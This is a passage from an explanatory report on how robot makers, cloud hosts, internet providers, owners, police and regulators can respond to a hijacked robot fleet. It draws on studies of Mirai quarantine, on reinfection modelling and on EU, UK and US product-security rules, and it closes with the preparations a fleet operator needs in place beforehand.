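A stop button that works without the main computer protects the person next to a hijacked robot, but the intruder still controls the rest of the fleet. The maker can usually act first to take back control, followed by its cloud host and the companies that carry its traffic, then the owners, the police and the regulators.

### The maker

A robot maker can revoke a stolen login, tighten its server permissions, send an over-the-air update or halt the fleet. It doesn't need a court order, because it controls its servers and customers normally agree to updates when they sign up. Subaru closed a security flaw within 24 hours, while SharkNinja took 141 days to change settings in its own Amazon account, so technical difficulty probably explains little of the gap.

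More of the delay came from getting the right person to accept that there was a problem. Pudu fixed its servers two days after it first answered the researcher, but it said the earlier emails had never reached it. Yarbo's customer support spent weeks defending the remote access, and the company later apologised for it.

Repairs to the robots themselves are slower. The UniPwn flaw was still open nearly five months after the researchers first wrote to Unitree.

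These times may be a poor guide to a real hijacking. In most cases, a researcher had explained the flaw to the maker. A maker under attack would start with confusing complaints from customers, and might have to remove the intruder from its own systems before it could use them. But it would have far more reason to hurry.

### The cloud host

Many robot makers rent their servers. SharkNinja's message broker, for example, runs on Amazon's cloud service. A cloud host can suspend a customer who breaks its terms, as Google did in July 2026 when it closed the accounts that NetNut used to control its malware.

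If the hosting company suspended a robot maker's account, every owner would lose the app at once, and robots that need the server might stop in the middle of a job. The host also can't easily add a missing ownership check, because only the maker knows which robot belongs to which customer.

Nobody has reported a cloud host stepping in to protect a robot fleet, so there is no response time to measure. The closest comparison is IPIDEA, the proxy company whose network Kimwolf used to reach devices in people's homes. IPIDEA closed that route 11 days after Brundage privately warned it. A cloud host would be most useful when the maker doesn't answer or is itself the suspect.

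### Carriers and internet providers

Network companies can filter traffic on their own equipment, as Sprint did for the Jeeps and Deutsche Telekom did during its router outage.

Filtering works when the attack uses a port or an address that legitimate users don't need. It works badly against an intruder who sends orders through the maker's message broker, because the owners' commands also come through the broker, and a provider that blocked it would disconnect every robot that relies on it.

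Providers can also deal with infected homes one at a time, since they know which customer has which address. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than 87 per cent of the Mirai-infected addresses they observed belonged to broadband providers. They then tested the effect of a provider cutting off infected customers.

### The quarantine trial

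The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and two Japanese institutions, worked with a medium-sized European provider with several million customers. The provider received daily reports of infected addresses from Shadowserver. It quarantined the affected customers in a walled garden where they could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and sources of antivirus software. Any other page they tried to open led to a notice about the infection and how to remove it.

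Customers could release themselves from quarantine by describing on a form what they had done. Those quarantined repeatedly within 30 days lost this option and needed help from the provider's staff. Quarantine ended automatically after 30 days.

From June to October 2017 the team followed 97 customers who received the provider's standard notice. In November it began a randomised trial with a clearer notice, assigning 40 customers to quarantine, 40 to an email with the same advice and 43 to a control group that got no notice for 14 days. The team also tracked infections among the provider's business customers and the customers of its budget brand. Neither group received such warnings.

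To count as clean, a customer had to disappear from three sources of infection data within 14 days and stay away for another 21.

| Group (Çetin and colleagues) | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, standard notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control group | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
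| Budget brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Half of the emailed customers the team later interviewed didn't remember receiving the message. Quarantine did better than no warning by a statistically significant margin, but that margin was only about seven more clean customers in a group of 40. The clearer notice did not significantly improve on the standard one.

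Most of the infections would have disappeared without a quarantine, because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. About 37 per cent of the infections in the control group vanished from the data within an hour. The business customers recovered more slowly, probably because companies leave their equipment running. Robot vacuums that sit on their docks all day may also stay infected longer. A quarantine would achieve less against malware that survives a restart, unless owners repaired or disconnected the device.

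An earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues covered 1,208 quarantined customers with all kinds of malware and found a similar result for Mirai. More than 85 per cent of the infections were gone after two weeks. The study had no control group, so it could not show how much of this was due to the quarantine.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider, while the benefit goes mostly to the victims of the botnet's floods. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk. Of the 97 who got the standard notice, 18 said they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10 per cent of infected customers, although they claimed to notify all the ones they knew about. That figure is old, but providers' incentives haven't changed much.

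An internet provider that quarantines hijacked robots would have to leave the maker's update server reachable, or the quarantine would block the repair. The provider could not quarantine robots that connect through a mobile network, because only the phone carrier can disconnect those.

### Why cleaning without repair fails

Only five of the 97 customers in the first part of the study appeared in the infection data again during the next five months. This surprised the researchers, because they had infected seven real devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, and six caught Mirai again. The average time to reinfection ranged from 2 to 47 minutes, depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

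A simple calculation shows how much depends on this reinfection rate. Suppose that clean but unrepaired devices become infected at a rate *r* per day, and that infected ones become clean at a rate *c* per day. The infected share stops changing when new infections balance clean-ups, which happens when the share is

*r* / (*r* + *c*).

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Reinfection rate *r* (per day) | Cleaning rate *c* (per day) | Infected share in the long run |
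|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |

Doubling the effort spent on cleaning lowers the infected share from 91 to 83 per cent, while cutting the reinfection rate to a tenth of its value lowers it to 50. A single clean-up has even less lasting effect. If the police cleaned every device overnight but repaired none, then at the first row's rates the infected share would climb back to about 61 per cent after one day and 88 per cent after three. If someone repaired nine in ten devices for good, the infected share of all devices would settle at no more than about 9 per cent.

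In the trial's laboratory tests, devices were reinfected after about 21 minutes on average, a rate of nearly 70 times a day per device. Five customers were reinfected in five months, or about 0.0003 times a day per customer. At the control group's cleaning rate of roughly 0.25 a day, the laboratory rate would leave more than 99 per cent of devices infected, and the customer rate about 0.1 per cent.

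So something in people's homes greatly lowered the reinfection rate. Some customers had disconnected the device or reset a router, which can close the route from the internet. But most of the control group's devices also stayed clean for at least three weeks, though their owners had received no warning, and Çetin and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this.

The formula also treats the reinfection rate as fixed. In a botnet like Mirai, the bots do the scanning, so cleaning enough of them around the world would lower the rate, but one provider's customers are too small a part of the botnet to lower it much. If a worm spread by Bluetooth among the robots at a single site, however, switching them all off at once would remove the source of reinfection.

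### The owner

An owner can unplug a robot or press its stop button without asking anyone, and nobody else can act faster on a single machine. Repairing a whole fleet owner by owner is slow, as the Jeep recall showed.

Owners also struggle to follow advice about devices they can't identify. In the quarantine trial, the provider knew which customer had an infection but not which device was infected. Of the 60 customers who remembered reading a warning, 22 said they had disconnected something, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. Only one mentioned updating a device's firmware. Roughly a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scan on their computer, which can't clean an infected camera, though most of them also ended up free of infection.

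Later studies found much the same. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran a second randomised trial with 177 customers infected by Mirai variants. Only 24 per cent of the notified customers took all five recommended steps, but 92 per cent took at least one. Following the advice made a successful clean-up more likely, and competing malware made it less likely.

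*Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a Japanese website where people can check their own connection, describes two smaller studies. In one, only four of 17 users completed every step. In the other, owners of storage devices infected with QSnatch, malware that survives a restart, usually removed it soon after a warning. Owners can therefore sometimes remove persistent malware, at least when the warning concerns a known kind of device.

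Japan also warns owners before their devices are infected. In its NOTICE programme, a national research institute scans for vulnerable devices and participating internet providers contact the owners, as *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) explains. These warnings are meant to reduce reinfections as well as current infections.

Robot makers could do better than any of these schemes, because they know each machine's serial number and usually have the owner's email address or an app on the owner's phone. A warning that identifies the robot and tells the owner what to do would avoid most of the confusion. But the trial's email results suggest a message alone isn't enough. A notice that appears when the owner next tries to start the robot would be harder to overlook.

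### Police, courts and regulators

Police need a warrant or a similar order, and in the router cases they acted six to 14 months after the starting points in the table below. Little of that time was spent in court, at least for VPNFilter, where the FBI seized the domain the day after an agent swore the affidavit. Police would therefore be slow to help against a hijacked fleet, but they could matter if the maker refused to cooperate or the intruder kept coming back. No court is publicly known to have authorised police to send commands to hijacked robots.

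Product regulators can press or order a company to act, but they rarely act on a device directly. America's road safety regulator took two days to get Fiat Chrysler to agree to a formal recall. Germany's BSI acted against BadBox devices by ordering internet providers to redirect the devices' traffic.

The published times are hard to compare because some are counted from a private report and others from a public scandal, so the table gives the starting point for each.

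| Who acted | What they did | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Subaru closed a flaw in a staff website | Within 24 hours | Researchers' report |
| Maker | DJI sent out its first Romo patches | About 2 weeks | Its own discovery |
| Maker | Pudu repaired its servers | 17 days at most | Researcher's first emails |
| Maker | Yarbo disabled its support tunnels | 26 days | Researcher's first contact |
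| Maker | Kia repaired its servers | 64 days at most | Researchers' report |
| Maker | SharkNinja narrowed its permissions | 141 days | Researcher's report |
| Maker | Unitree had not closed UniPwn on its robots | More than 146 days | Researchers' report |
| Proxy company | IPIDEA closed the route to home networks | 11 days | Private warning |
| Phone carrier | Sprint blocked the Jeeps' open port | 2 days | *Wired*'s article |
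| Internet provider | Deutsche Telekom cut affected customers from 900,000 to 400,000 | 2 days | Start of the outage |
| Internet provider | Quarantined customers got rid of Mirai | Median 26 hours; 92% within 14 days | Notice to the customer |
| Owners and dealers | Jeep recall repairs | 38% in 3 months; 98% in 18 months | Start of the recall |
| Police | FBI seized VPNFilter's domain | 9 months | First router collected |
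| Police | FBI deleted KV from routers | About 6 months | First public warning |
| Police | FBI disabled Raptor Train's malware | 14 months | Discovery |
| Regulator | NHTSA obtained a formal recall | 2 days | *Wired*'s article |

The two-day responses all followed an outage or a press report. Yarbo also disabled its tunnels only after Makris published. Publicity is a risky way to speed up a repair, because criminals read the same articles. Legal deadlines could pressure makers without that risk.

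### Makers' legal duties

Since 11 September 2026 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents and any flaw that someone is actively exploiting. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready* (2026) that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily until then. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available or, for an incident, a month after the fuller notification. Makers must also tell affected users. The duty covers products that were already on sale when it took effect.

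Reports go simultaneously to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform described in ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). A response team normally shares reports with its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission says the team may withhold a report on security grounds in exceptional circumstances.

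The Act's duty to report exploited flaws would have missed most of the robot cases. ComplexDiscovery quotes the Act's definition of an exploited flaw, which requires "reliable evidence" of malicious use. A researcher's demonstration isn't evidence of malicious use, so SharkNinja could still have taken 141 days without having to report the flaw. The Ecovacs hijackings of 2024 probably would have met the definition. A maker that keeps no useful logs is less likely to find evidence of misuse, so the definition also somewhat rewards poor record-keeping.

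Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely, give people a way to report flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act does not cover cars because they have their own rules.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists the official correction. Makers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the old rules and the new, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines that reach the market before 20 January 2027 need only meet the old rules.

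The regulation makes protection against tampering a safety requirement for machines. According to Nemko, a testing company, makers must ensure that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard, and must protect control software from unauthorised changes. An emergency stop that a stranger can release over the internet would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The regulation is more relevant to Yarbo's kind of flaw than the reporting duty is, but it won't help people who already own a mower with that flaw. Household appliances such as robot vacuums mostly fall under other EU rules.

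Since 29 April 2024, Britain's product security rules have barred makers from selling consumer devices with a shared default password. Each device must have its own password, or the owner must choose one. Makers must also publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply updates. Yarbo's single administrator password is the kind of weakness these rules prohibit. The rules do not require a server to check who owns a robot, so a vacuum with the DJI or Shark flaw could have complied with the password rule.

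### American import rules

The United States instead restricts products by where they are made. The ban on approving new foreign-made robots comes from the Federal Communications Commission's "Covered List". The agency added foreign-made drones to the list on 22 December 2025, home routers on 23 March 2026 and advanced robots on 28 July 2026.

The robot entry covers more than humanoids and robot dogs. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes a covered robot as a networked mobile machine that weighs over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), has sensors and can navigate at least partly by itself. Yarbo's mower seems to fit that description. The entry excludes cars, drones and fixed industrial robots, among other things. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, reports that automated warehouse vehicles may count even if they follow set paths.

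The FCC's Covered List can't take a hijacked robot out of service. The FCC confirms that owners may keep the machines they have and that the list doesn't affect federal agencies' purchases. According to *Covered List Roundup*, published by the law firm Wiley in October 2026, a maker that wants an exemption must commit to moving production to the United States. Moving production may reduce a foreign government's influence over the maker, but it doesn't add an ownership check to the maker's server.

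The FCC has become quicker to exempt software updates from its rules. It first waived them for updates to listed drones on 21 January 2026, a month after the listing, but it issued the waivers for routers and robots on the same day they were listed. In May it extended the drone and router waivers until at least 1 January 2029. The waivers cover software that patches security flaws, but hardware changes need separate permission. In October the agency granted the first such permission for a robot already on the market. A maker that had to rewire its robots' emergency stops might also need permission.

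Since 13 October 2026, devices that contain certain chips or other logic components from companies on the list can't receive approval either, wherever the devices are made. Permanent rules for equipment approved before it was listed are still pending.

### What a fleet needs ready beforehand

Whether anyone can halt a fleet safely on the day of an attack depends on preparations by the maker and, for larger fleets, by the organisation that runs the robots. None of these laws provides that ability.

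The maker first needs an inventory of every robot, its software version and its location. The inventory should include robots in storage and models the maker believes are unaffected, since Fiat Chrysler wrongly believed that about one of its Jeep models. It should also show how many robots share a street or building. It needs to be available offline, since an intruder on the maker's servers could alter or delete it.

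Each dangerous robot needs a physical stop button that no remote command can release, and a robot that can pin someone down also needs a sensor that stops it when nobody can reach the button. Machines that aren't safe without power need a separate circuit that moves them to a safe position before the stop cuts power. People who work near the robots should know where the button is.

Stopping every robot at once can be dangerous, as the robotaxi cases showed, so the operator should plan a staged halt. It could stop giving out new jobs, let robots finish or move out of the way, and then shut them down in groups, starting with those that could hurt someone. The robots need to be able to carry out these steps without the maker's server. The operator should also decide in advance who can skip the stages and order an immediate stop.

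Each update needs a digital signature that the robot checks before installing it. Otherwise an intruder who reaches the update server can send malware to the whole fleet. Mozi's bots accepted any instruction signed with the right key, whoever held it, so a robot maker should keep its signing key away from the servers that distribute updates. If an update fails, a robot should also be able to return to an earlier version, but not to one known to be vulnerable.

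The hardest preparation is arranging for a second party that can act if the maker has gone out of business, ignores warnings or is itself the attacker. The operator of a large fleet can partly fill this role by controlling the robots' SIM cards and inspecting updates before they reach the machines, as Ruter planned for its buses. Households can't do this, so they would depend on a phone carrier, a national response team or some independent body with the necessary access.

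Anyone with that access would also be a target for hackers and could misuse it. Letting the second party disconnect robots or start the staged halt, but not send them software, could limit the danger. A repair would then still require the maker, or a copy of its source code and signing key that a neutral organisation releases under agreed conditions. If the maker is suspected of building the backdoor, the copy might not be enough, since somebody would have to check the code first. The agreement should also settle who pays if the second party halts a fleet by mistake, because otherwise a carrier or host may hesitate for as long as a slow maker does.

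Finally, the operator should rehearse all of this with the people who would have to take part. An exercise could have shown beforehand how long San Francisco's dispatchers would have to wait on hold for Waymo. DJI's first patch missed some of its servers, so a rehearsal should check that a repair has reached every machine, not just that it was sent. It should also test the emergency stop. With the blades or other tools removed, one person presses the button and a colleague tries to restart the robot from the app.
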